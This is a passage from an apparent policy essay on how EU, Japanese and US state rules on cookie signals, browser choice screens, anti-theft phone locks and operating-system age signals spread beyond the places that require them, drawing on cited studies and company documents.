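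Article 88b went further. A user would choose once in the settings of a browser or operating system, which would send the choice to each site in machine-readable form. Sites would have to obey the signal instead of asking again, although media companies would be exempt. According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*, this duty would start only once technical standards were available. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, already exists, and researchers have used it to test whether sites obey California's opt-out rules.

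The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, removed Article 88b from its draft on 18 June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). Google had asked for the deletion. Heer (2026), in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*, quotes its objection that the article would tie the law to a "proven-failed architecture". Others in the industry objected that the article would give browsers and operating systems control over consent. Google would gain some of that control because it makes Chrome, the most popular browser, but its large advertising business could lose money if many users set their browsers to refuse.

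Consumer and privacy groups want the signal restored. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) called it one of the few proposals in the package that would deliver real simplification. The privacy group noyb argues that removing it will mean billions of clicks a year for Europeans. In noyb's *Open Letter*, a coalition of 19 civil society organisations, businesses and academics urges the EU to end the cookie banner. The coalition wants a signal that can express a separate choice for each company and each purpose, which would partly address the concern that a single browser setting is too crude.

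The negotiating position that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 places no duty on browsers, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, instead of the six the Commission proposed, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Without consent, sites could also measure adverts that don't rely on a visitor's profile and limit how often an advert appears. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists further exemptions for audience measurement and device security.

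None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the Parliament could still restore the signal when it negotiates with the Council and the Commission.

If the signal returns, browsers may adopt it more widely than websites do. A browser maker could offer the setting worldwide, since the same feature would work everywhere and cost little to include. But a website could still check each visitor's IP address and obey the signal only for visitors in Europe, just as many sites now wait for consent only there.

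## Choice screens under the Digital Markets Act

A choice screen is a list of competing services, such as web browsers or search engines, from which a user picks a default. Without one, the company that makes the operating system or the phone picks the default, and most people keep it. Users can still choose the pre-installed service, but they have to do so deliberately. Like a consent banner, a choice screen is software, so a company can show it in only one region.

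The European Commission first obtained a choice screen from Microsoft, which had bundled its Internet Explorer browser with Windows. Under a 2009 settlement, Microsoft showed Windows users in Europe a ballot of browsers from 2010 to 2014. A technical error hid the ballot from about 15 million users between May 2011 and July 2012, and the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million.

The next case concerned Android, Google's phone operating system. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because it licensed its app store only to phone makers that pre-installed Google Search and the Chrome browser. A lower court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, and the EU's highest court upheld that amount on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). The judges also accepted that users tend to stay with pre-installed apps, and that Google had not shown that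 quality or preference alone explained their behaviour.

Google had meanwhile introduced choice screens. From April 2019, Android users in Europe saw a list of browsers and a list of search engines when they opened the app store after an update, and they could install as many as they liked (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, 2025). Google later replaced this with a version in which rivals had to pay for a place.

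Article 6(3) of the Digital Markets Act made the remedy a standing duty in March 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the Act's first two years, gatekeepers must let users easily change defaults and uninstall apps that the device does not need. They must also show choice screens for browsers, search engines and virtual assistants, but only where the Commission has designated the service. It has designated Windows but not Edge, Microsoft's current browser, so Windows has no browser choice screen. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, complains in *Six Million Selections Later* that this leaves about 310 million computers in the EU without an equivalent choice.

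### What Apple and Google built

Apple's screen lists Safari and up to 11 other browsers in random order. To qualify on the iPhone, a browser normally needs at least 5,000 downloads in the EU in the previous calendar year. Apple then takes the most downloaded ones in each country, so the Czech list includes Seznam.cz and the French list includes Qwant.

In the first version, users could tap "Not Now" and keep Safari. Anyone who chose another browser was sent to its App Store page to install it. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2024, concerned that the design was keeping users from a real choice. Apple redesigned the screen for iOS 18.2, which came out that December. Users now have to scroll through the whole list before choosing and can no longer put off the choice. If they pick a rival, its icon can take Safari's place on the home screen. Apple also showed the new screen to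 everyone who still had Safari as their default. The Commission closed the investigation in April 2025.

Google shows its screens mainly when someone sets up a new or factory-reset phone, and only if Chrome is the default browser. Google's own Pixel phones also show them on existing devices. Most Android users would therefore see the screen only when they next bought a phone, while iPhone users saw theirs once they had updated and opened Safari. On Android, the user picks one of 12 browsers and then a search engine. Chrome has usually stayed in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen even when the user picked another browser.

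### How much the screens changed

Studies of market share have found small effects. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) compares EU countries with other high-income countries, using monthly data from StatCounter, which counts page views on more than 1.5 million websites. It uses each EU country's earlier figures and those of the comparison countries to estimate what that EU country's figures would have been without the Act. Decarolis and colleagues studied earlier interventions in the search market.

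| Intervention | Share measured | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Windows browser ballot, 2010 (Vasquez Duque) | Internet Explorer | −2.1 points |
| Android choice screens in Europe (Decarolis and colleagues) | Google Search | less than −1 point |
| Russian order on Android (Decarolis and colleagues) | Google Search | more than −10 points |
| Turkish order on Android (Decarolis and colleagues) | Google Search | more than −10 points |
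| Digital Markets Act, to early 2025 (Vasquez Duque) | Google Search | −0.56 points |
| Digital Markets Act, to early 2025 (Vasquez Duque) | Chrome | −1.8 points |

The Russian and Turkish results don't show that choice screens can work on a large scale. Russia required one, but the screen offered only two alternatives to Google, the Russian services Yandex and Mail.ru, and Google also had to end its exclusive agreements with phone makers. Turkey required no choice screen. It barred Google from demanding or paying for exclusive placement, and Huawei, a popular brand there, then made Yandex the default on its phones. Huawei owners could end up with a different search engine without doing anything. Vasquez Duque concludes that changing the default moves far more people than asking them to choose.

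Browser makers report much larger effects. The European Commission cites a 250% increase in new users at Aloha, a small browser, and a doubling of Firefox's daily users on iPhones and iPads in Germany and France. Mozilla says people have selected Firefox on choice screens more than six million times since the rules took effect, and that retention is five times higher among people who chose it that way. New users are a weak measure of success, though. Opera also reported more downloads after the Windows ballot in 2010, but the ballot reduced Internet Explorer's share by only about two percentage points.

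*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on use over time. It compares the number of daily Firefox users in the 27 EU countries with the number in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. Two of the seven researchers work at Mozilla, which supplied the data. From the fifteenth month after the duty began, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple's devices than it would have been without the screens, and 12% higher on Android.

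In the monthly estimates, the gain on Apple's devices was about 43% in the second month and 57% in the ninth, and it reached 113% only after the redesign. Showing the new screen to everyone who still used Safari probably contributed, although the effects of individual design features can't be separated. On Android, the estimated gain is 33% to 68% among people who saw a screen, based on survey data on how often people replace their phones. This rough calculation suggests that low exposure on Android explains much of the difference between the two systems.

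These gains are consistent with tiny changes in market share because Firefox started small. A browser with 0.4% of the market gains only 0.4 percentage points if its use doubles. Vasquez Duque found that Firefox and Opera gained more than any other browser, but each gained less than half a point. Vasquez Duque's data also end in early 2025, when the gain that Akesson and colleagues measured was still growing. Neither study estimates what happened to Safari, the browser that could lose the most users from Apple's choice screen. The figure for Chrome is hard to interpret because Chrome is the default on many Android phones but one of the alternatives on the iPhone.

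Vasquez Duque thinks most people keep Google and Chrome because they like them, which fits the small changes in market share. Akesson and colleagues' results suggest that defaults hold back at least some browsers. Both can be true, since a choice screen can matter a great deal to a small browser while barely affecting a large one.

### How an iPhone decides who is in the EU

To show a feature only in the EU, a phone has to work out whether its user counts as being there. Apple describes its test most fully for alternative app stores, which users in some regions can install alongside its own App Store. According to Apple's *About alternative app distribution*, the phone goes through these steps:

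1. It checks the country of the user's Apple Account, which must be an EU country.
2. It checks where it is, which must also be in the EU.
3. It does this processing on the device and sends Apple only an indicator of whether the user is eligible, not the location.
4. If the user later leaves the EU, apps from alternative stores continue to open, and the user can update them for up to 90 days. Installing a new one requires going back.

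Requiring both conditions keeps the group small. An American tourist in Paris doesn't meet the first condition, and a French person living in New York doesn't meet the second. The grace period covers people who are only travelling. Apple first set it at 30 days in March 2024, as Android Authority reported. With iOS 27.2, EU users will also be able to install new apps from outside the App Store during their first 90 days abroad, according to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*.

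The second step is harder to fool than the IP address check that websites use. *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* (hsu.cy, 2024), an analysis of Apple's code and settings files, quotes the manual entry for countryd, the program that estimates the country. The program combines the phone's own location, the mobile network's country code, signals from nearby Wi-Fi access points and the country that nearby devices estimate they are in. Routing internet traffic through Germany changes the IP address that websites see, but not the mobile network around the phone.

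### A switch that works for many rules

Apple uses one system for many regional features. Its phones hold a file with an entry for each feature, listing the conditions a user must meet and any grace period. The entry for outside payment systems in apps, for example, covered phones in the EU with an EU account, and iPhones and iPads with a South Korean account. Both had a grace period of 30 days. According to kirb.me (2024), Apple can change the file on its servers at any time, and phones should apply the new version within a few days.

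With the file, Apple does much of the work of a regional build only once, because it can reuse the file format, the checks and the program that estimates the country. The next rule then needs a new entry, and extending an existing feature to another country can be as simple as adding a country code to a list. hsu.cy traces the system to a 2021 South Korean law on app payments, and Apple expanded the system for the Digital Markets Act. Apple names many of the features after chemical elements in order, such as hydrogen for app stores and carbon for browser engines, and had reached cobalt, the 27th element, by September 2024. 9to5Mac found the country-estimating program in iOS 16.2, more than a year before the EU's new features went live.

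The switch lowers D, the cost of keeping a separate version in the earlier comparison. Some of D also falls on other companies. The EU requires Apple to allow browsers that use their own engine, the part that turns a page's code into what the user sees, instead of Apple's WebKit. According to kirb.me, a browser maker has to offer this as a separate app from its worldwide version. A company like Mozilla would then have to maintain two iPhone browsers, while Apple maintains one list of countries.

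Alternative app stores show how Apple uses the switch. Before the Act, iPhone users could download apps only from the App Store. In March 2024, Apple opened the iPhone to other stores in the EU, where users can now choose from several, including the Epic Games Store and AltStore PAL. Apple (2024) cited "unavoidable increased privacy and security threats" as its reason for limiting the change to the EU. It checks every app from outside the App Store for malware, but it leaves content rules to the other stores.

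Apple also has a financial reason to confine the change. Under its EU terms from October 2026, its standard commission is 26% on purchases made through its own payment system and 5% in apps that users install from elsewhere, although in the second case it also saves the cost of processing the payment. Either reason would make Apple want to confine the change, so we can't tell from the outcome which one mattered more.

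Apple has extended some of the changes it made because of the Act beyond the EU. The European Commission reports that users worldwide can now transfer an eSIM, the digital version of a SIM card, between iPhones and Android phones. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser competition, says Apple also lets AirDrop, its file-sharing feature, work with Android phones worldwide. The group thinks this resulted from Apple's work to meet a separate duty under the Act to let rival products work with its operating system. Apple has also given app developers everywhere more data on how their apps perform.

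Apple loses little by offering these features outside the EU, and some are less useful if they work only there. A traveller who could share files with an Android phone in Madrid but not in Miami would find the feature confusing. Apple can cheaply limit a change to one region, but it seems to do so mainly when it would lose something by making the change worldwide.

The choice screen would probably cost Apple money even if few users changed browsers. Open Web Advocacy estimates that Apple loses $200 million in annual revenue for each percentage point of browser share Safari loses. The group opposes Apple's browser rules and has an interest in a high figure. But even a tenth of that loss would probably exceed the cost of limiting the screen to Europe, since the switch for doing so already exists, and Apple gains nothing obvious from showing the screen elsewhere.

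### Japan's smartphone law

Choice screens have spread through law instead. Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act took full effect in December 2025 and imposes many of the same duties on Apple and Google as the Digital Markets Act. The July 2025 guidelines from Japan's competition authority require a choice screen for browsers, easy changes to default settings and an end to bans on rival browser engines, according to Open Web Advocacy.

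Apple complied with the law in iOS 26.2 and again limited its changes to the country that required them. Apple's *Changes to iOS in Japan* describes a choice screen that appears the first time a user opens any browser, not just Safari. Safari users in Japan can also pick a search engine from a list on the browser's start page. Users there can delete Safari, install other app stores and set the iPhone's side button to open another company's voice assistant. On Android, Google sets its own criteria for the Japanese list of search engines, which require a provider to have a free app in Google's store and support Japanese or English.

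Apple's work to support alternative app stores in the EU made it easier to support them in Japan. Apple's *Participating in alternative distribution for specific regions* shows one software framework behind the stores in the EU, Japan and Brazil, where they became available with iOS 26.5. An app can use the framework to check which region applies and adjust what it offers. The rules still differ, since users in Japan and Brazil can install other stores only on iPhones, while users in the EU can also install them on iPads. Developers can offer ordinary apps for download from their own websites only in the EU. Apple therefore has to write, negotiate and support separate terms for each region, even though the software is shared.

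India and the UK have also moved toward requiring choice screens. India's competition authority ordered Google in 2022 to let people choose a default search engine when they set up an Android phone, and Google said in January 2023 that it would add a choice screen there. A 2024 UK law lets the country's competition authority impose tailored duties on large technology firms it designates. By October 2025 the authority had designated Google for search, and both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. It had also listed choice screens for search among its first planned measures.

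Each new law of this kind should make a worldwide version more attractive, as in the earlier cost comparison, but less so if Apple can easily turn the required features on country by country. If it can add Japan with little more than an entry in a file and a new set of terms, it can keep adding countries one at a time. The rules can then spread by law to many countries (de jure) without Apple applying them in the rest (de facto).

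### Contactless payments

Apple did open one feature well beyond the region that required it. iPhones use an NFC chip, a short-range radio, for payments in shops, and until 2024 only Apple Pay could use the chip for this. In July 2024, in a competition case separate from the Digital Markets Act, the Commission made commitments by Apple legally binding for ten years. Apple must give other payment apps free access to the chip in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

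These apps use host card emulation, in which software in the app acts as the bank card. Users can make such an app their default and open it by double-clicking the side button, as with Apple Pay. At first Apple applied a strict regional test with no grace period, and in April 2024 kirb.me reported that the phone went back to Apple Pay as soon as it left the area. Apple now describes the feature as open to users based there. It also covers car keys, hotel keys, event tickets and similar uses.

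In August 2024, a month after the commitments became binding, Apple announced that it would open contactless payments to other apps in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US, starting with iOS 18.1. The terms differ from those in the EU, where access must be free. In these countries, apps use the Secure Element, a protected chip that stores payment credentials and that Apple Pay also uses, and developers have to sign a commercial agreement with Apple and pay fees.

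The fees help explain why Apple opened the chip in countries where the EU's commitments didn't apply. Banks pay Apple when their customers use Apple Pay, so free access worldwide would have put that income at risk. By charging for access, Apple could replace some of the lost income and perhaps earn more from uses that Apple Pay didn't cover. This made G, the profit lost by shipping the feature elsewhere, small or even negative.

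Pressure from other governments probably also contributed to Apple's decision to open the chip. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice sued Apple for monopolising the smartphone market, partly for keeping other digital wallets from using tap-to-pay. Opening the chip for a fee gave Apple an answer to that complaint. The timing suggests that the EU case also played a part, but it doesn't establish whether Apple would have opened the chip in the US without that case.

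## Anti-theft locks on smartphones

An anti-theft lock, which politicians and journalists called a "kill switch", makes a stolen phone useless to anyone who can't sign in as its owner. Like browser choice screens, the locks are software that a firm could limit to one region, but Apple and Google made them a worldwide default. They did so after two US states passed laws on the locks and officials in New York, San Francisco and London campaigned for them.

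### How the lock works

Before these locks, a thief could erase a stolen phone, set it up as new and sell it. Apple's version, Activation Lock, prevents this by linking the phone to its owner's account on Apple's servers. According to Apple's *Use Find My and Activation Lock for lost devices*, the lock now turns on automatically with Find My, a feature for locating lost devices. Find My turns on automatically when the owner sets up iCloud, Apple's online service, on a phone with location services on.

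If a thief erases the phone, set-up goes as follows, according to Apple's *Activation Lock security*:

1. After the thief picks a Wi-Fi network, the phone asks an Apple server for an activation certificate.
2. If the phone is locked, it asks for the account details of the owner who turned on the lock.
3. Without them the phone gets no certificate, and set-up can't continue.

Erasing a stolen iPhone doesn't remove the lock, because the record is on Apple's servers. Taking the phone abroad doesn't help either, since an iPhone has to activate through Apple in every country.

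Google's equivalent, factory reset protection, relies on a key kept in a block of the phone's storage that survives a reset, according to Android Authority's *Here's how Android 15 blocks thieves from bypassing factory reset protection* (2024). A thief can reset the phone from its recovery menu without unlocking it, but set-up will then ask for the owner's Google account or screen lock. An owner can clear the protection before selling the phone by resetting it from the settings menu.

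### The Minnesota and California laws

Minnesota acted first, in May 2014. Its law, Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Sec. 325F.698* (2025), requires new smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state to come with an anti-theft function or be able to download one, at no cost to the buyer. The law doesn't specify what the function must do or require the phone to offer it to the owner. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reports a technology journalist's criticism that the law was toothless because it did not require a kill switch.

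California's law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014), has the same start date but demands much more:

- The lock must be able to block calls, texts, browsing and apps for anyone except an authorised user, while leaving emergency calls available.
- Once on, it must survive a factory reset and stop anyone else from reactivating the phone on a mobile network.
- The phone must prompt the owner to turn on the lock during first set-up.
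- The owner can refuse the lock, or turn it off later.
- A shop that knowingly sells a phone without such a lock risks a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

Fortune (2014) described California as the first state to require anti-theft locks to be on by default. The law's text is slightly weaker, because it only requires phones to offer the lock by default at set-up, when every owner would see the offer.

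### The order of events

- June to August 2013: New York's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney started Secure Our Smartphones, a campaign that pressed phone makers to act against theft. Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013) records that London joined in August.
- September 2013: Apple added Activation Lock to iPhones with iOS 7, but owners had to turn it on.
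- 15 April 2014: The wireless industry's trade association, CTIA (2014), announced a voluntary commitment covering new models first made after July 2015 for sale in the US. Phone makers and operating system companies promised a free anti-theft tool.
- 24 April to 8 May 2014: The California bill fell two votes short in the state Senate, then passed by 26 to 8 on a second attempt, according to Consumer Federation of California's *SB 962* (2014).
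- 14 May 2014: Minnesota's governor signed its law.
- June 2014: Google and Microsoft promised kill switches in the next versions of their phone operating systems.
- 25 August 2014: California's governor signed its law.
- September 2014: Apple turned on the lock by default with iOS 8, as PYMNTS reported.
- March 2015: Google released Android 5.1, which turned on the protection automatically for owners who set a screen lock and added a Google account.
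- 1 July 2015: The Minnesota and California requirements took effect.

### Did the laws cause the spread?

Apple's lock came before both laws, so neither can be the reason it exists. The prosecutors' campaign may have influenced Apple, but it started only about three months before iOS 7 came out, and Apple had probably already begun work on the lock.

The laws had more influence on the defaults. Apple made its lock automatic within weeks of the signing in California. It must have nearly finished iOS 8 by then, but it could have been preparing for the law since the spring. *California smartphone 'kill switch' bill advances* (Thompson, 2014) reports that Apple and Microsoft dropped their opposition after the bill was amended, before the Senate vote in May.

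The evidence is stronger for Android. Naked Security's *Android Lollipop 5.1 brings promised anti-theft “kill switch”* (2015) notes that Google's earlier tool for locking and wiping a phone remotely did not meet California's definition, while the new protection appeared to. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) passes on a reader's observation that Google and Microsoft made their promises only after Minnesota acted. The deadline for new phones probably mattered more for Android than for the iPhone, because Google couldn't update most existing phones itself. In March 2015, only about 3% of Android devices were running any version of Android 5.

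The voluntary commitment was probably also a response to the threat of a law. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) lists letters supporting the bill from as early as February 2014, and the industry announced its commitment nine days before the first Senate vote. Motorola, Nokia, Sprint, T-Mobile and Huawei signed the commitment but still opposed the bill. They disagreed with its author mainly over the default. Companies opposing the bill argued that preloading a lock that was on unless the owner opted out would remove customer choice. The author replied that voluntary measures left too much for each owner to do.

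The laws therefore seem to have sped up a change that Apple had already begun, and to have pushed Android beyond Google's existing tools. Neither law applied to phones sold in London or Tokyo, so the firms had their own reasons for making the lock a default there.

### Why a worldwide default suited the firms

A phone thief can't see whether a phone has an anti-theft lock. California's legislature included this finding in its law and concluded that the locks had to be ubiquitous to work. As an invented example, suppose a thief can sell a phone without the lock for $300 and a locked one, for parts, for $30. If 20% of phones have the lock, a stolen phone is worth $246 on average. If 90% have it, the average falls to $57. A thief who wouldn't take the risk for less than $100 would stop once about 74% of phones had the lock. This effect shows why the committee's analysis compared the locks to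 vaccination, which can stop a disease from spreading once 80% to 95% of people are immune.

Fewer owners would use anti-theft locks if left to choose, partly because people without a lock still benefit when others use one. The 2014/15 Crime Survey for England and Wales found that only 53% of phone owners used a PIN or lock code and 21% had installed an app to lock the phone remotely, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016).

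Thieves can, however, tell one brand from another. In San Francisco, according to Elmer-DeWitt, iPhone thefts fell by 38% after Apple introduced its lock, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 12%. If thieves were switching brands, a maker without a lock would have had a reason to add one. But thieves still stole far more iPhones than Samsung phones, and the rise in Samsung thefts might have reflected the company's growing sales.

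For Apple and Google, locking phones everywhere had few drawbacks. The owner signs in to an account that most people set up anyway, and doesn't see the lock unless someone resets the phone. The lock doesn't interrupt people repeatedly, as consent banners do, or reduce the firm's advertising or app-store revenue. It also gives people a reason to keep an Apple or Google account. The profit lost by shipping the feature elsewhere (G in the earlier cost comparison) was probably negative, so even a cheap regional switch wasn't worth using.

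A regional lock would have worked less well because people carry phones across borders, so a thief in San Francisco would have come across many phones without one. Manufacturers indicated that they would not make a separate phone for California and that most phones sold in the US would meet the state's standard, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015). *California Governor Signs Landmark Leno Bill Addressing Smartphone Theft* (Nathan, 2014) reported that the bill's author had predicted this when the governor signed it.

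The locks also spread with little help from further laws. A 2015 bill in the North Dakota Legislature used wording close to Minnesota's, but by then the main operating systems already had the feature. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, asked the industry to strengthen its commitment. CTIA (2015) agreed to make anti-theft tools available on all smartphones, free to US consumers, from July 2016.

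### What happened to phone theft

The officials behind Secure Our Smartphones published most of the early figures, which Time and CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reported:

| City | Released June 2014 (Time) | Released February 2015 (CIO) |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Apple products −19% | Smartphones −16%, iPhones −25% |
| San Francisco | iPhones −38% | All robberies and thefts −22%, smartphones −27%, iPhones −40% |
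| London | iPhones −24% | Smartphones stolen from the person −40% |

The June figures for San Francisco and London compare the six months before and after Apple introduced the lock. The New York figure covers the first five months of 2014.

These falls can't measure the effect of the state laws, which didn't apply until July 2015, and they also include the effect of other changes. Robberies and thefts of all kinds fell by 22% in San Francisco, so the gap between that fall and the 40% fall for iPhones is better evidence for the lock than the 40% alone. The city's transit agency reported a 77% drop in smartphone thefts after it hired more police officers to patrol the system. In London, the police had started Operation Ringtone in February 2013, adding patrols where thefts were common and working with second-hand dealers to identify stolen phones.

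The UK Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) estimated the lock's effect by comparing daily thefts of iPhones and Samsung phones in London before and after iOS 7. By early January 2014, iPhone thefts had fallen by 3 to 15 a day more than expected from the existing trend. London had almost 100,000 reported phone thefts in 2013, and over half of the stolen phones were iPhones, or roughly 140 a day. The estimated effect was therefore about 2% to 11%, well below the 24% that officials announced. However, the estimate covers less than four months, when many owners had not yet turned on the lock. Police intelligence also indicated that the black-market price of iPhones had fallen, as would be expected if the lock deterred theft.

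Phone thefts continued to fall. In England and Wales, the share of owners who had a phone stolen dropped from 1.7% to 1.2% between the 2013/14 and 2014/15 surveys, the largest fall in years. The Behavioural Insights Team thought manufacturers' security features had probably played a significant part, but couldn't be certain. In London, iPhone thefts fell from over 1,000 a week in 2014 to 800 in 2015, but Apple's share of all stolen phones rose from 56% to 58.8%.

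The locks did not end phone theft. London had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*. Police data for 2015 show about 70,000 thefts, although the two counts may not cover the same offences. Thefts and robberies fell to 71,867 in 2025 and were down a further 19% in the first eight months of 2026.

The causes of the recent fall are just as hard to separate. The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026) reports that police give significant credit to sharing data with Apple, including whether stolen phones reconnect to mobile networks. CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* reports that police credit a dedicated task force. *Apple global security change 'protects phones from being stolen'* (Carey, 2026) reports that Apple's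 related security change is global, so work with one city's police again led to a change for iPhone owners everywhere.

### The objections and what came of them

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, opposed the California bill, warning lawmakers in a letter that police or criminals could exploit a mechanism that can disable every phone sold in the state (EFF, 2014). The law makes government requests to cut off service through the lock subject to an existing statute that limits such shutdowns. EFF replied that the statute would also show officials how to cut off service legally, and that owners rarely change default settings. The feared abuse doesn't seem to have followed, but Apple still runs the servers that determine whether an iPhone can activate.

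EFF also feared that a legal mandate would entrench the makers' own locks and discourage better ones from other companies. The law left the choice of technology open, and makers have kept changing their locks, largely because thieves kept getting past them. In *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (2015), the criminologist Graham Farrell pointed out that networks had blocked stolen phones by serial number since the 1990s, but thieves reprogrammed the numbers or sold the phones in countries that didn't take part. He thought a kill switch that owners could reverse might fail in similar ways.

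For years, people kept finding ways to turn off Android's anti-theft protection by skipping the set-up program that asked for the owner's account. Since Android 15, skipping the program no longer turns off the protection. The phone also blocks new Google accounts, screen locks and apps until someone enters the owner's details.

California exempted second-hand sales from its law, but an honest buyer can still end up with a locked phone if the seller forgets to remove their account. The lock makes stolen phones harder to sell, and Farrell found a Canadian recycling firm that refused to pay for Apple devices with Find My still on. Apple ran a web page where buyers could check a device for a lock before paying, but removed it in January 2017 without explanation. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Activation Lock Website Played Key Role in Hack* (2017), hackers had been using the page to find valid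 serial numbers, which they needed to unlock other devices.

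## Age signals from the operating system

California's law on anti-theft locks added a prompt to the set-up of new phones, and the state's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) adds a question about the user's age. The operating system must ask it when someone sets up an account, then tell apps which age range the user falls into. The Act covers computers as well as phones, and the version that became law in October 2025 also covered operating systems that volunteers write and give away.

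The legislature amended the Act in September 2026, before it took effect. On 24 November 2026, EFF's *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) still listed the Act among the Californian laws due to start on 1 January 2027, when its main duties begin. No court had tested the Act by July 2026, when EFF (2026) wrote to lawmakers about the amendment.

### What the Act requires

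An operating system provider is anyone who develops, licenses or controls the operating system on a computer, phone or other general-purpose device, according to the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). The amendment excludes anyone who distributes the system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. If the operating system has an account set-up feature, the age information passes through these steps:

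1. An adult, or a parent if the user is a child, enters the birth date or age of the device's main user.
2. The operating system converts this into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
3. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The developer then counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. It must rely on the signal unless its own records clearly and convincingly contradict it.

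Nobody checks the age the account holder enters, and the Act bars companies from prompting the user to change it. Before 1 July 2027, providers must offer a way to enter an age on devices set up before 2027. Providers may send only the minimum information the Act requires, and neither they nor developers may pass the signal to others for unrelated purposes.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. A provider whose negligence affected 10,000 Californian children could owe $25 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and a provider that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for a wrong signal.

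Utah and Texas passed stricter age laws for app stores earlier in 2025. Both require firms to verify ages and get parental consent, while California accepts whatever age the account holder enters and puts more of the work on app developers. A platform that meets California's rule therefore doesn't automatically meet the other two.

### What Apple, Google and Microsoft built

Apple's age signal came before California's AB 1043, so the law can't be the reason Apple built it, though Apple may have expected laws of this kind. Apple's *Helping Protect Kids Online* (February 2025) described a way for parents to share a child's age range with apps without revealing the birth date. Apple then gave developers the Declared Age Range API, which apps use to request that range (WWDC Notes, *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app*, 2025).

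Apple and Google have both built age signals. According to *Apple and Google's Age Signals are a HUGE Win*, a possibly outdated account by the advocacy group Educate and Empower Kids, these signals applied only in Utah, Texas and Louisiana. Both companies could add California in the same way.

Microsoft announced its Windows Age API in September 2026. Its *Safe Participation Framework* (2026) describes the API as a source of trusted age signals for developers. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Age Signals for Apps* (2026) reported that the API was not yet active that month, but that Microsoft planned to turn it on in a Windows release later that year. Bitdefender reported that people who test early versions of Windows already had access.

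Windows sorts users into five age brackets: under 10, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. Merging the youngest two gives the four that California requires, so Microsoft can use the same brackets there and in places that treat children under 10 separately. But Windows lets users deny an app access to their bracket, and the Californian Act has no exception for users who refuse. Microsoft may therefore need a different setting in California.

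Microsoft has presented the age signal as a feature for the whole Windows ecosystem, in a post that Holwerda (2026) quotes in *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories*. It limited a more demanding measure, new age verification for Xbox users, to the UK. Microsoft's *Uplifting and empowering young people for an AI future* (2025) attributes that measure to UK regulation.

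The difference between the two measures fits the earlier cost comparison. Users can state their age in seconds, so a firm loses little by asking everywhere (G is small). Checking an identity document or a face costs the firm money for each user, and some people will give up rather than do it. The firm therefore has good reason to limit these checks to countries that require them.

### Privacy and free speech

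EFF dropped its opposition to the 2026 amendment but still opposes the Act itself, which it considers a threat to online anonymity, privacy and security. It sees AB 1043 as part of a wave of proposals that encourage or require age verification. A state that requires every operating system to ask users their age could later require users to prove it.

The Act could also restrict speech indirectly. Once a developer counts as knowing that a user is 14, it may remove lawful material rather than risk breaking another law on children's data or content. An adult who wants to read or post without giving personal details would still have to enter an age first.

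Supporters can point out that the signal carries only an age bracket and that users can lie about their age. Taylor (2026), a Linux contributor who opposes the age laws but wrote code to help projects comply, makes both points in *My First Contribution to systemd*. He compares the age question to the birth-date boxes on websites in the early 2000s. He also argues that keeping one protected record on the computer is safer than letting every app ask for a birth date and store its own copy.

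The Act allows developers to request the age signal repeatedly, so if a child opens an app every day, its developer could see the bracket change on the child's 13th birthday and infer the birth date. An operating system could prevent this by storing only the bracket, but someone would then have to update it by hand as the child grew up.

Users can easily enter a false birth date, which weakens both sides' arguments. People willing to lie can protect their privacy, but the signal will miss many of the children the Act aims to protect. Taylor called a self-reported birth date "hilariously pointless" as a check on age, but he added the code because projects that ignored the law could face large penalties.

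### Why open-source systems are hard to split

A Linux distribution is an operating system made from the Linux kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, and many other open-source programs. Anyone may download one, copy it to a USB stick, install it offline and pass it on. User accounts usually exist only on the computer itself. The makers therefore often have no list of users and no way of knowing which copies are in California.

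Apple's regional switch relies partly on each user's Apple Account, and most distributions have no equivalent. A distribution's makers could check the IP address of each download, but a copy downloaded in Germany can end up on a laptop in San Diego. The installer could ask where the computer is, but users could give any answer, as they could when asked their age. The cost of a reliable regional build (D) therefore includes more than a few extra hours of programming.

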